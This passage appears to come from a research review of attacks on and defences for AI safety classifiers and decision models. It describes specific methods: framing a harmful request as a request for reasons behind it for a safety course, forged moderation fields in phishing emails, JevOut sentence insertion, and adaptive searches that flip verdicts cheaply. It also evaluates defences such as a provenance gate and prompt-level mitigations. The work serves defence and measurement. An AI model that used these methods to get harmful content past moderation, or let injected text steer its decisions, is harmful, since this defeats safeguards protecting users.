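5. If the trusted decision differs from the original one, it stands only if the probe answers "no" with a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise the case goes to a human reviewer.
6. A case also goes to a reviewer if the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two decisions. In all other cases the gate returns the trusted decision, and it reports any case in which the outside text would have led to a different one.

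The sarcastic film review that Jev scored at 0.50 goes to a reviewer. Its score without comments is halfway between two levels of the scale, so it doesn't clearly indicate either one.

### A correction and a comment that arrive together

In an invented case, a company that rents out holiday flats uses a typed decision model to decide whether a balcony is dangerous. A balcony counts as dangerous if its railing is lower than 100 cm, and the company closes it if the model returns a probability above 0.5. The record for one adults-only flat lists the railing's height as 110 cm, and the model returns 0.10.

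Two entries then arrive on the same day. The company's inspector, who has authority over the facts, corrects the height to 90 cm. The flat's owner, who has no such authority, writes that the limit is really there to protect small children. Given both entries, the model returns 0.40, which would keep the balcony open.

The gate removes the owner's comment and runs the model again. With only the correction added to the record, the model returns 0.85. The rule probe returns "no" with a probability of 0.92, because the inspector changed a measurement and not the limit. The gate therefore closes the balcony and reports that outside text would have kept it open.

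To save computation, a gate could skip the third question unless the new entries change the decision. That would fail here because 0.10 and 0.40 both mean "safe", so the decision would look unchanged even though the comment had cancelled the correction. Wang and colleagues therefore have the gate obtain the trusted decision every time.

The first row below is this case, and the other two start from the same record with different entries.

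| New entries | Record alone | With all entries | Without outsiders | Probe says "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector corrects the height, owner comments | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.92 | Dangerous |
| A rival landlord argues that the balcony is unsafe | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Not needed | Safe |
| Inspector writes that the limit should be 120 cm | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Human reviewer |

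In the last row, the inspector may well be right about the limit. But a different limit would change the question, and the inspector's authority over the facts doesn't include authority to change the rule.

### Why outside text can't affect the result

The proof is short. Call the record *s*, the authorized entries *A* and the unauthorized entries *U*. The gate's result depends on three things:

- the original decision, which the model makes from *s*
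- the trusted decision, which it makes from *s* and *A*
- the answer to the rule probe, which also comes from *s* and *A*

None of them involves *U*, so no change to *U* can change the result. The model reads *U* once, in the second step, and its answer there determines only whether the gate reports an attempt.

The proof assumes that the application labels every source correctly and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Jev comes close to meeting the second assumption. If both are true, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the gate works, because the attacker's text never enters the calculation.

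Except in the cases it escalates, the gate therefore gives the same answer as a system that never shows the model any outside text. A developer who doesn't need a record of attempted manipulation could delete the unauthorized entries and skip the second step. The rule probe would still be useful, since it guards against an authorized person accidentally changing the question.

### What the tests add to the proof

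Wang and colleagues replayed all 75 successful attacks on Jev against the gate, which held 74 of the changes and escalated the other case. Defences that rely on extra instructions or markers in the prompt blocked 41% to 57% of the same attacks. The gate also blocked all 225 attacks that had worked on the other five models.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the test could hardly have produced a failure. The replayed cases contained no authorized entries, so unless the gate escalated a case, it could only return the decision the model had made without the comments. The researchers had picked cases in which that decision was correct. The test does confirm that the software does what the proof requires.

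A smaller test is more informative because it checks whether legitimate changes still get through. It used 18 records whose correct answers a simple program could work out. Each record had one authorized change of fact. The 42 unauthorized variants across the 18 records asserted facts, reinterpreted the criterion or stated a conclusion. With the gate in place, no model followed any of them.

| Model | Unauthorized variants followed without the gate | Authorized changes that the gate held or escalated | Accuracy with the gate |
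|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 11.9% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Laya | 56.2% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 46.2% | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 7.1% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Kev, 9 billion | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Strands | 21.6% | 6.2% | 77.4% |

The smallest model often misclassified a new fact as a new rule, and the gate stopped 45.5% of its legitimate changes. With only 18 records, that must be 5 out of 11, so it is a rough estimate. Jev's rate of zero is also imprecise, because even if all 18 changes went through, the true rate of wrongly stopped changes could be about 15%.

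The gate does not correct errors that a model makes on its own. The largest version of Kev followed none of the unauthorized variants even without the gate, yet its accuracy with the gate was only 75%.

### Keeping track of who wrote what

Much of the difficulty in using the gate lies outside the model. If a support agent pastes a customer's email into the case notes, the gate treats the customer's words as a trusted part of the record. Wang and colleagues conclude that an application has to label text when it enters the system. The gate also can't tell when an attacker has taken over an authorized person's account. Only the rule probe limits what the attacker can change, and it doesn't protect against false facts.

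Software can make the labels hard to forge. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) studied AI agents that store notes from past conversations and use them to answer later questions. Sharma's system adds a cryptographic signature to each note as it is written and ignores any note without a valid signature. In tests with 15 company scenarios, unsigned false notes inserted by an attacker misled the agent 93% to 100% of the time without the signature check, and never with it.

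A signature shows where a note came from but not whether it is true, so an ordinary user could still get a false note signed. Sharma therefore added a second defence, in which the system answers the question several times from random samples of the notes and takes the majority verdict. One false note stored with 20 legitimate ones still succeeded in 8% of trials.

The gate holds back genuine corrections from outsiders as well as manipulations, and Wang and colleagues recommend sending such comments through an authorized reviewer. They did not measure how much this lowers accuracy. Jev got 80 of the 300 test questions wrong without any comments, and honest comments might have corrected some of those answers.

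Excluding outsiders' text could have considerable drawbacks in one of the proposed uses, moderation systems that read reports from users. A report is text from an outsider, but it may also be the only sign that an apparently friendly message is part of a harassment campaign. If reports can't affect the score until a reviewer has confirmed them, the platform needs enough reviewers to read them.

### When the attacker wrote the text being rated

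The gate removes text about a case, but in most content moderation the attacker's text is the case itself. A chatbot filter has to rate the user's message, and a phishing filter has to rate the email. If the software removes the outsider's words, nothing remains to rate. If it keeps them as the record, the proof still holds but offers no protection, because the wording that lowers the score is now in the part that the gate keeps. The locksmith story and the persuasive rewrites that changed Jev's verdicts would still get through.

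A developer can still apply the principle to part of the input. The forged moderation results that got phishing emails past Jev were extra fields that looked as if the system had produced them. For tasks of this kind, Li and colleagues advise against passing Jev fields an attacker can write as trusted input. An application that creates those fields itself and discards any that arrive from outside would remove the forgeries. An attacker could still use the body of the email for the sentence about a training example, which made Llama Guard 3 miss most of the phishing it had caught.

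Code is easier to divide because comments don't affect what a program does. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that analysing code separately from its comments, or removing unverifiable comments first, generally protected automated code reviewers better than telling them to distrust comments. Separation helped less when a later stage could overturn the first analysis. Emails and chat messages are harder to divide because the wording that might mislead the classifier is also part of what it has to judge.

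## Whether a lowered score is always a mistake

Preventing a score from falling helps only if the original score is still right. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever a harmful request that a classifier had flagged passes after someone adds text to it. This is easy to measure, but added text can change what the right score is. For example, a man climbing through a kitchen window at midnight looks less alarming if the added text says that the homeowner is holding the ladder.

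The new text may contain information that actually lowers the risk. It may also change what the sender is asking for, so that the lower score is correct for the new request. If either happens often, some reported attack success rates are too high, and a defence that restores the original score will sometimes reverse a correct decision.

### A request for reasons instead of instructions

The strongest attack on moderation in the comparison by Li and colleagues is also the most doubtful as an attack. They began each harmful request with a sentence asking only for a general explanation, for a slide in a safety course, of why someone might do such a thing. This got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% to 28% past the GLM judges, and 9% past Jev.

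The sentence gives a teaching purpose and limits the answer to reasons. Li and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up that tested each part separately, leaving the harmful request unchanged. The table shows the share of flagged requests that passed.

| Added text | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching purpose only | 0% | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
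| Request for an explanation only | 0% | 56% | 57% | 53% | 55% | 32% |
| Both | 9% | 56% | 54% | 26% | 26% | 15% |

The last row is a rerun, so two of the GLM figures differ slightly from the first test.

The request for an explanation was enough by itself to lower every LLM judge's score. Adding the teaching purpose made no real difference to the GPT judges and roughly halved the effect on the GLM judges. Li and colleagues suggest that calling something training material marks the topic as dangerous, and that asking senders to state a purpose might be an easy defence.

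The purpose may matter more than the first row suggests, though. In that condition, the researchers replaced the request for an explanation with its opposite, a demand for full detail. They didn't test a purpose that leaves the level of detail open.

Jev passed requests only when both parts were present. Its confidence was low for all seven of those requests, so a deployment that escalates uncertain verdicts would have sent them to a reviewer. The request for an explanation alone lowered Jev's average severity from 2.53 to 2.23, just above the recipe's limit of 2.0. A slightly stronger sentence could turn some blocks into reviews, although a pass would also require low hazard probabilities.

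### Why a pass may be correct

TypeSafe's severity question is about the harm that could follow if the chatbot complied, and complying with a request for reasons usually does little harm. Under the recipe, a message that touches a sensitive topic but would do no real damage if answered should score 1. Another question covers requests for help with physical harm or lawbreaking, and an explanation of people's motives isn't obviously that kind of help.

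The GPT judges may therefore have answered both questions correctly. Li and colleagues interpret the difference as Jev scoring the harmful request inside the message, while the LLM judges score the answer that the message asks for.

Asking for a high-level outline of the steps, or presenting the request as a thought experiment, got at most 8% of flagged requests past any system, so a promise of vagueness was not usually enough to get past the judges. Asking *why* instead of *how* may make the difference, but the researchers did not test a request for a general account of how.

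Jev also flagged 27% of the harmless requests in the same task, compared with 9% to 17% for the LLM judges. Li and colleagues suspect that Jev's stricter reading explains both results.

A pass is harmless if the chatbot then gives only the reasons, but it is a mistake by the classifier if the chatbot also describes the method. Li and colleagues did not record the chatbot's answers, so the 56% measures how often the verdict changed and can't be read as an error rate.

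### What the chatbot's answers would add

There is some evidence that rating answers gives very different results from rating requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source dataset, but only 3.7% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in 50.5% of cases. (This is a different team from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, who studied persuasive rewriting.)

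That figure exaggerates the gap. About five in six of the malicious prompts were labeled malicious because they contained an injected instruction, which may ask for something harmless. Whether a prompt got a harmful answer depended heavily on the chatbot, and this finding generalizes better. Of the 509 prompts that got a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 got one from exactly one model, and only 18 got one from all seven. A classifier that rates the likely answer is therefore also rating a particular chatbot, and its score may be wrong for another.

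It is hard to tell from the prompt alone whether the answer will be harmful. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete exchanges to recognise harmful ones. Fewer than half of the exchanges that each classifier flagged were harmful when it saw only the prompt, compared with 58% to 75% when it also saw the full answer. Classifiers trained on prompts alone might do better without the answer.

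The answers also have to be judged, and judges disagree. When two people labelled the same 1,050 exchanges, one found 161 harmful and the other 103. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how two automated judges, one GPT and one Llama, labelled small language models' answers, and found agreement of 0.75 on one safety test and 0.81 on another. The disagreements, mostly about ambiguous answers, made the ranking of the models unstable.

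Even so, recording the answers would be a clear improvement. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar checked a sample of replies to persuasive requests and found that few gave harmful help. A similar result for requests for explanations would make the GPT judges look much better.

### New facts in an earlier attack

A changed decision may also be correct because the attacker has changed the case. This is the main dispute over JevOut, an attack built to redirect typed decision models towards a wrong option chosen in advance (Xu, Song and colleagues, *JevOut*, 2026). It adds up to four natural-sounding sentences to the material the model reads and leaves the question and options unchanged. In one climate ethics example, Jev gave the correct definition a probability of 0.97, but after the attack added a sentence about a related issue, it gave a wrong definition a probability of 0.54. Across seven datasets,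 JevOut redirected 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions.

Xu and colleagues allow the inserted sentences to state new facts, as long as the original answer stays correct. To check this, they gave three annotators 250 successful cases without telling them which option the attack was aiming for. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 91.6% of the additions read naturally, kept the original answer correct and contained no decisive evidence for another. The figure for 100 unsuccessful additions was 93%.

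Wang and colleagues ran the official JevOut code on their own 300 questions and got a much less favourable result. The attack redirected 125 of the 221 decisions Jev had made correctly. A language model not used in the attack found new facts in the added text in 99 of those 125 cases. Only 24 met all the conditions Wang and colleagues set for their own fact-invariant comments.

Two people then examined 30 random successes from each of three attacks without knowing which attack had produced them. Both found a new fact in 17 of the 30 JevOut cases. They found no new facts in the fact-invariant comments or in notes from *JevAdvBench* in which an observer simply names a wrong answer.

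Removing the doubtful cases changes how the attacks rank. The last two columns of the table below show the raw rate multiplied by the share of cases that the two people accepted. A case counts as rejected in the lenient column only if both people found a violation, and in the strict column if either did.

| Attack on Jev | Raw success | After the model's check | Lenient human estimate | Strict human estimate |
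|---|---|---|---|---|
| JevOut | 57% | 11% | 25% | 8% |
| Fact-invariant comments | 35% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| Observer's opinion | 17% | Not reported | 17% | 17% |

JevOut falls from first place to second or third, depending on the standard. The human estimates are rough because they rest on 30 cases per attack, and JevOut's lenient figure could match that of the fact-invariant comments. The two main attacks also received the film-review questions in different forms. On the long stories, where both attacks received identical input, the check reduced JevOut's successes from 40 to 2 and the comments' successes from 44 to 40.

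The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams asked different questions. Xu and colleagues asked whether the original answer was still correct, while Wang and colleagues asked whether the text added any fact at all. A note that it rained on the day a library book came back late is a new fact, but the fine is still due. So the changed decisions in the 99 cases weren't necessarily correct, but nobody can assume they were wrong.

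Wang and colleagues' two annotators barely agreed on whether the added text changed the correct decision. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08, and it rose only to 0.14 after clearer instructions. Xu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.79 on whether the original answer remained correct. It isn't clear which figure is more typical, because the two groups read different samples under different instructions, and kappa can be low just because one answer is rare.

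An attack that works by adding false facts is still dangerous for someone running a classifier. Wang and colleagues' definition would count it as manipulation, because the facts come from an outsider. Their check is useful for counting proven errors, but it shouldn't be used to rank attacks by how much damage they could do.

### Disputed labels in safety benchmarks

Attack studies also assume that the benchmark's labels are right. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a selection of GLiGuard's apparent errors and concluded that a substantial share were problems with the labels. Prompts labelled unsafe included a question about how to "wipe out the competition", a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number, and "Are you doing well today?", a fragment of a longer conversation. A prompt from someone looking for a hit man was labelled safe.

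Some missed prompts reflect disagreements about policy. The ones that the researchers examined from OpenAI's moderation set were all personal accounts of accidents, injuries or past self-harm. A service might reasonably flag such an account to offer support, but the writer isn't asking for anything harmful.

Zaratiana and colleagues did not count the doubtful labels, and they were judging their own model. They also looked only at cases where the model and the label disagreed, so a wrong label that the model matched would have stayed in its score as a success.

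*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the guard model's developers reviewed 1,420 of its failures against their own written policy. They attributed 77% of its misses to errors in the benchmark, compared with 3% of its false alarms. If they are right, the benchmark greatly overstates how much harm the model misses. But part of what they count as error is disagreement between their policy and the benchmark about what is harmful.

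Other audits also find a lot of disagreement. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people reviewed cases where a safety system flagged content labeled safe in the benchmark, and they changed a label only if all three agreed with the system's reasoning. The rate of changed labels was still 14.7% for one dataset and 14.4% for another. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that new human labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset.

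The WildGuardMix result is especially relevant to framing because annotators changed labels from safe to harmful for 18.7% of prompts with adversarial wording, but only 7.0% of the others. The study attributes this difference to adversarial wording hiding harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. If so, some prompts were mislabelled as safe because the manipulation worked, and a classifier that detects the disguised harm is counted as raising a false alarm.

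Wrong labels can also inflate the attack success rate. Suppose a classifier flags 80 requests labelled harmful, of which 10 are actually harmless. After rewording, 8 of those 10 pass and so do 4 of the other 70. The reported rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%, but the rate for the truly harmful requests is 4 out of 70, or about 6%. The harmless requests are probably closer to the threshold, so rewording may well change their classification more easily. This should matter less for the comparison by Li and colleagues, because the harmful requests in it were mostly blatant.

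Label errors can reverse a comparison between classifiers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether Jev and GPT-6 could tell which of 240 answers the supplied evidence supported. With the benchmark's labels, Jev was slightly more accurate, at 87.5% compared with 86.7%. After human reviewers corrected 28 labels, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%, though neither model's judgments had changed. This wasn't a safety test, but label errors could cause the same reversal in one.

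### Rating the topic, the request, the answer or the intent

Many of these disputes come from treating "risk" as one quantity. A classifier might rate a message's topic, its request, the chatbot's likely answer, or the writer's intent. Four invented messages to a chatbot that usually refuses to help with burglary show that these ratings can differ a lot.

| Message | Topic | Request | Likely answer | Intent |
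|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks why people break into storage units | Sensitive | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| A tenant who has lost the key asks how to open a padlock | Sensitive | Could help a thief | Could help a thief | Harmless |
| A thief asks what time the storage site closes | Ordinary | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| A thief asks outright for help with a break-in | Sensitive | Harmful | A refusal | Harmful |

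A classifier that blocks the student's request has probably rated the topic. One that passes the second thief's request may have correctly predicted that the chatbot would refuse, but it would be a poor choice for a chatbot with less safety training.

In TypeSafe's recipe, the question about harm and lawbreaking rates the request, and the question about self-harm rates the writer's state of mind. The severity question rates the answer the chatbot would give if it complied, so a likely refusal doesn't lower the score. The recipe settles conflicts by ranking the possible actions, so the final action for one message can depend on the request, and for another on the writer's state of mind.

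The view that unclear questions are to blame is compatible with any of the four, as long as the developer chooses one and writes it down. The general-explanation result is decent evidence for this view. The recipe's criteria don't specify whether a harmful request still counts when the message asks only for the reasons behind it, but a criterion could.

Defences that recover the plain request assume that the request is what matters. SRD-Guard instructs its rewriter to keep the sender's actual aim, so a faithful rewrite would still be a request only for reasons and could rightly get a low score. A rewriter without this limit would restore the block by making the message more harmful than the sender wrote it. Scoring the whole exchange avoids this problem because it includes the actual answer.

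Checking claims of safety mostly means checking intent and circumstances, such as who is asking and whether anyone has approved the case. In the general-explanation attack, the only claim to check is the one about the training slide. The limit on the answer is an instruction to the chatbot, so it can't be true or false. Since that limit produced the whole effect on the LLM judges, a defence that distrusts claims would have little to check.

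The Provenance Gate assumes that the score applies a fixed rule to facts from trusted sources. An outsider's stated intent does not affect the score unless an authorised person confirms it. In the general-explanation attack, the gate would restore the block only if the software treated the limit on the answer as an outsider's comment and removed it, leaving the harmful request to be rated on its own.

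### An experiment to separate errors from reasonable judgments

Researchers could test the general-explanation case by sending every version of each request, including those the classifiers blocked, to several chatbots. Raters who know neither the version nor the classifier's verdict would use a written definition to decide whether each answer gives usable help. Passing a message would count as an error if the answer gave usable help and as reasonable if the answer was harmless. Answers to the blocked messages would show how often a classifier was too strict.

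At least one of the chatbots should have little safety training, because refusals by safety-trained chatbots would make careless passes look correct. The test should also include a request for a general account of how something is done, to find out whether the word "why" makes the difference.

Measuring how often the passed requests lead to harmful answers would take more requests than the original comparison used. GPT-6 Astra passed about 44 of the 79 requests it had flagged. Even if none of the answers to those 44 gave usable help, the true share of harmful answers could be almost 7% at 95% confidence.

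A phishing email or a case record doesn't come with a correct answer to check against. One group of people could answer the classifier's question about the original cases, and another group could answer it about the same cases with the added text. If the two groups' decisions differed about as often as the classifier's did, the added text probably contained good reasons to decide differently. Framing can sway people too, so some of the cases should have correct answers that a simple rule can determine, like the 18 records Wang and colleagues used to test the gate.

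## Whether the defences survive an attacker who adapts, and what they cost

Most of the defences described so far were tested on attack texts written before the defence was in place. A real sender whose message gets blocked can rewrite it and try again. Defences also slow systems down and flag harmless messages, and somebody has to read what they flag.

### Why recorded attacks are an easy test

Recorded attacks may fail against a new defence even if an attacker could easily adapt to it. Each recorded text succeeded against the undefended model, often after a search for wording that worked on that model, and almost any change to the prompt can make that wording fail. In an adaptive test, the researchers turn the defence on first and then let the attacker search again.

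Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One of the defences marks off text by its source, and another repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. A standard set of recorded attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

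These defences protected chatbots and AI agents, not risk scores, and Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The gap between adaptive and recorded attacks can be smaller than they found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strong on recorded attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive attacks raised the success rate against one defence only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini, and against some weak defences they succeeded less often than the recorded ones. It therefore makes sense to test a defence with both kinds of attack and judge it by whichever succeeds more often.

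Searching also makes a large difference against typed decision models. In *JevAdvBench*, a single attempt flipped 13.1% of Jev's correct decisions in a sample of cases, and the full search flipped 43.2% in the same sample. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *JevBreak*, where they attacked seven decision models on 240 texts. Fixed attack texts got the attacker's chosen answer from Jev 7.5% of the time, and tailored ones did so 36.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, used through a decision-only interface, the figures were 20.9% and 88.2%. A successful attack cost at most about two cents. A human reader would probably notice the added text, because it openly named the wrong answer, but many of these systems are meant to spare people from reading the text.

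Accuracy without an attack was a poor predictor of how well a model resisted the tailored attacks. Cloudflare's model, Clef, got 95.4% of the texts right and GPT-6 Luna got 95.0%, but the tailored attacks succeeded 69% of the time against Clef and 88% against Luna.

### Six defences on Jev

The most useful comparison for risk scores is in the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. Besides their Provenance Gate, whose result cannot depend on outsiders' text, they tested six defences that do let the model read that text:

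- **Instruction** tells the model that outside comments are unverified opinions and must not change its answer.
- **Delimiting** encloses the comments in special symbols and tells the model not to obey anything between them.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the comments with a marker and tells the model that marked text is untrusted.
- **Repeating the task** restates the question after the comments.
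- **A confidence threshold** sends an answer to a person if its confidence is below 0.8 or, for a yes-or-no question, if the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.
- **A rule filter** asks the model whether the comments change or reinterpret the rule, and discards them if it answers yes.

The researchers replayed the 75 sets of fact-invariant comments that had changed Jev's decisions. They then reran the attack from the start against each defence, on about 60 questions.

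| Defence | Recorded attacks blocked | Successes in a new search, without and with the defence | Fall in success | Effect with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 55% | 20, 14 | 30% | 220 of 300 correct |
| Delimiting | 57% | 20, 14 | 30% | 214 of 300 correct |
| Datamarking | 49% | 21, 16 | 24% | 215 of 300 correct |
| Repeating the task | 41% | 21, 13 | 38% | 219 of 300 correct |
| Confidence threshold | 64% | 21, 13 | 38% | 26% of correct decisions escalated |
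| Rule filter | 65% | 21, 8 | 62% | 219 of 300 correct |

With no defence, Jev got 219 of the 300 questions right, so the four prompt defences reduced its accuracy little or not at all. It got five fewer right with delimiting, a difference small enough to be noise.

Four of the six defences gave only about half as much protection against a new search as the replay suggested. Repeating the task looked like the worst defence on recorded attacks, but against a new search it did at least as well as the other three prompt defences. It may not be the best of these four, because they differed by at most three successes and the researchers attacked each defence only once. Three searches against undefended Jev gave 21, 24 and 22 successes, so a difference of two or three can easily be chance. Every defence reduced successes by more than chance would explain, but none came close to stopping the attack.

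The rule filter held up best. It flagged 46 of the 51 recorded comments that reinterpreted the criterion, which had been the most effective kind of argument. The new search still succeeded against the filter eight times, six of them with other kinds of argument. The filter could also discard helpful comments, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often.

### The best prompt defence depends on the model

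Wang and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on five other typed decision models, with the same four prompt defences. The table gives the share of each model's recorded attacks that each defence blocked.

| Model | Attacks replayed | Instruction | Delimiting | Datamarking | Repeating the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75 | 55% | 57% | 49% | 41% |
| Laya | 29 | 10% | 7% | 48% | 21% |
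| Kev, 0.8 billion | 52 | 6% | 12% | 52% | 25% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 44 | 34% | 16% | 18% | 34% |
| Kev, 9 billion | 43 | 40% | 47% | 19% | 42% |
| Strands | 57 | 4% | 9% | 35% | 23% |

Datamarking was the best choice for three models and the worst for the largest Kev. A plain instruction blocked more than half of the attacks on Jev but only 2 of 57 on Strands. These results come from replays, so they probably overstate how well every defence works, but they are good evidence that a developer can't pick a prompt defence from someone else's results.

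The wording of an instruction matters too. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared the eight classifiers) tested two versions on four decision models. The models did 1,440 small arithmetic tasks on a simulated web page, where an outsider's comment gave either a false answer or a false reading of the figures. Telling Jev to ignore outside information cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to 10%. With the same instruction, the rate was 42% for GPT-6 Luna's decision interface.

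The other version told the models to weigh the comment against the original records. On Jev, this reduced the success rate of false answers from 62% to 44% but raised that of false readings from 61% to 67%. False readings also succeeded more often against two of the other three models. A model that follows this instruction gives the comment some weight and may then calculate correctly from the wrong figures.

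Updating a model can change which attacks work. With no special instruction, the success rate of false answers fell from 62% against Jev 1.13 to 19% against Jev 1.14, while the success rate of false readings rose from 61% to 71%. Birur and colleagues recommend repeating attack tests after every model update.

### Hiding the probabilities

An attacker who sees a score move from 0.72 to 0.69 learns that the last change helped, so it seems sensible to show senders only the final action. Li and colleagues tested this in their October comparison with a small adaptive search. For each system, they used the 50 blocked requests closest to the threshold and allowed at most eight queries per request.

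The search got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra when the probabilities were visible, and 4 and 14 when only the action was visible. Hiding the probabilities did not clearly help, although successful searches against Jev then needed a median of six queries instead of four. With only 50 requests per system, the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. Jev also had an advantage because the search drew mostly on phrases that already worked on LLM judges.

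A longer search might benefit more from the probabilities than one limited to eight queries. But hiding the probabilities in one product does little if the attacker can pay to practise on the same model elsewhere. Jev's speed makes this practice easier, as the whole search took about 200 seconds and cost five cents on Jev, compared with about 1,600 seconds on GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether low confidence reveals a manipulated score

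A confidence threshold is attractive because the model already returns a confidence score, so the check needs no extra query. It only works if manipulated ratings have low confidence scores, and the October and November studies seem to have conflicting results on whether they do.

In October, the strongest attack on Jev in moderation was the request for a general explanation. It weakened the action on 19 of the 79 flagged requests, moving 12 from block to review and 7 to pass. All seven passes had a confidence below 0.7, so escalation would have caught them. This is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the true share of passes with a confidence of 0.7 or higher could still be as much as about a third, at the usual 95% confidence level.

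In November, the confidence threshold missed 27 of the 75 recorded attacks, or 36%. It also escalated 56 of the 216 decisions that Jev had made correctly without any comments.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how Wang and colleagues set their limits. They counted an attack on a yes-or-no question only if it pushed the probability to 0.6 or above, or to 0.4 or below. Their threshold escalated yes-or-no answers only between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would almost certainly miss any attack that counted. If it missed all 20 of these attacks for this reason, it caught 48 of the other 55, or 87%, which is much closer to the October result.

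The attacks also differed. In October, the researchers added one fixed sentence that made the request look milder, and they did not select the results for high confidence. The November search kept revising its comments until the answer was clearly wrong. The questions also included long stories, which Jev often got wrong even without comments, so low confidence on some correct answers is to be expected.

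A fixed text can still produce confident mistakes. When Li, Wu and colleagues added a false answer to the page, Jev 1.13's accuracy fell from 95% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 83%. Three quarters of its mistakes on tasks it had previously got right had a confidence of at least 80%. A comment that supplies a definite answer may leave the model more confident than one that makes a harmful request sound milder.

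*JevAdvBench* measured how attacks affect a service that acts automatically at a confidence of 0.8 or more. It used cases that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. Under attack, 41.3% of them fell below the threshold and went to a person. Of the decisions the service still carried out, 23.5% were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut that error rate to 7.9%, but the service then handled only 37.7% of the cases by itself.

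Tang and Zheng also conclude from their review that confidence is much less informative on adversarial inputs. The reason is partly statistical. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* applies a standard bound, under which a developer needs about 300 labelled decisions with no errors to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the decisions above a threshold are wrong. That guarantee covers only new texts that resemble the sample, and an attacker can write texts that don't.

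Low model confidence is a decent reason to escalate a case, but if an outsider could have influenced the case, high confidence is a poor reason to trust its score.

### Letting the model reason first

Typed decision models are fast partly because they answer without writing out any reasoning. Li, Wu and colleagues tested how this affects speed and accuracy by comparing GPT-6 Luna's decision interface with the ordinary chat version of the same model. On 48 of their tasks, with the instruction to weigh comments cautiously, the decision interface answered 38.5% of the manipulated inputs correctly. The chat version answered 95.8% correctly after an average of about 28 tokens of reasoning, or roughly a sentence. Its average response time was 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for the decision interface.

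Reasoning accounts for less than half of the improvement, and other differences between the two interfaces account for the rest. The attacker's answer won 51% of the time in the decision interface and 20% of the time in the chat version with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on in the chat version reduced the rate to 4%.

The attacks in this test were also fixed in advance. Birur and colleagues ran their adaptive search against both versions of the same model, on different tasks, and the results were much less reassuring. The search succeeded 88.2% of the time against the decision interface, 76.5% against chat without reasoning and 59.9% against chat with high reasoning. Moving to chat raised the cost of each success about sevenfold, and high reasoning raised it by roughly another 25%. Even then, each success cost only about six cents, not counting the text that the model generated.

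Whether the delay matters depends on the job. A mail filter can wait two seconds, but a browser agent that makes dozens of decisions in a row may become irritatingly slow. In the October comparison, Jev's median response time was 0.7 seconds and the LLM judges' medians ranged from 4 to 24 seconds, so replacing Jev with a judge adds far more delay than adding a sentence of reasoning to Luna did.

Other defences require extra queries. The Provenance Gate adds at most one, and checking claims in a separate step adds one before the verdict. SRD-Guard needs a rewriting query and 24 ratings for each message. Prompt defences and confidence thresholds add no queries, which is probably part of their appeal.

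### What false alarms do to a review queue

The larger burden is often on people's time. In the October moderation task, Jev flagged 27% of the harmless requests, while the LLM judges flagged 9% to 17%.

These rates are not forecasts for ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in that test were designed to resemble harmful ones. In the same study, Jev flagged none of the 100 harmless emails and none of the 100 harmless tool outputs. A service whose users often ask about sensitive subjects could come closer to the higher figure.

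*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which studies Jev as a first check on the work of other AI systems, relates the size of the queue to three quantities: the share of cases that have a problem (*π*), the detection rate (*r*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*). It follows that

share escalated = π × r + (1 − π) × f

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier detects 80% of the harmful ones, and a person spends two minutes reviewing each message it flags. The table uses the highest and lowest false-alarm rates from the October comparison.

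| | 27% false alarms | 9% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages in the queue | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless messages in the queue | 2,673 | 891 |
| Total reviews per day | 2,753 | 971 |
| Share of the queue that is harmful | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| Reviewing time per day | 92 hours | 32 hours |

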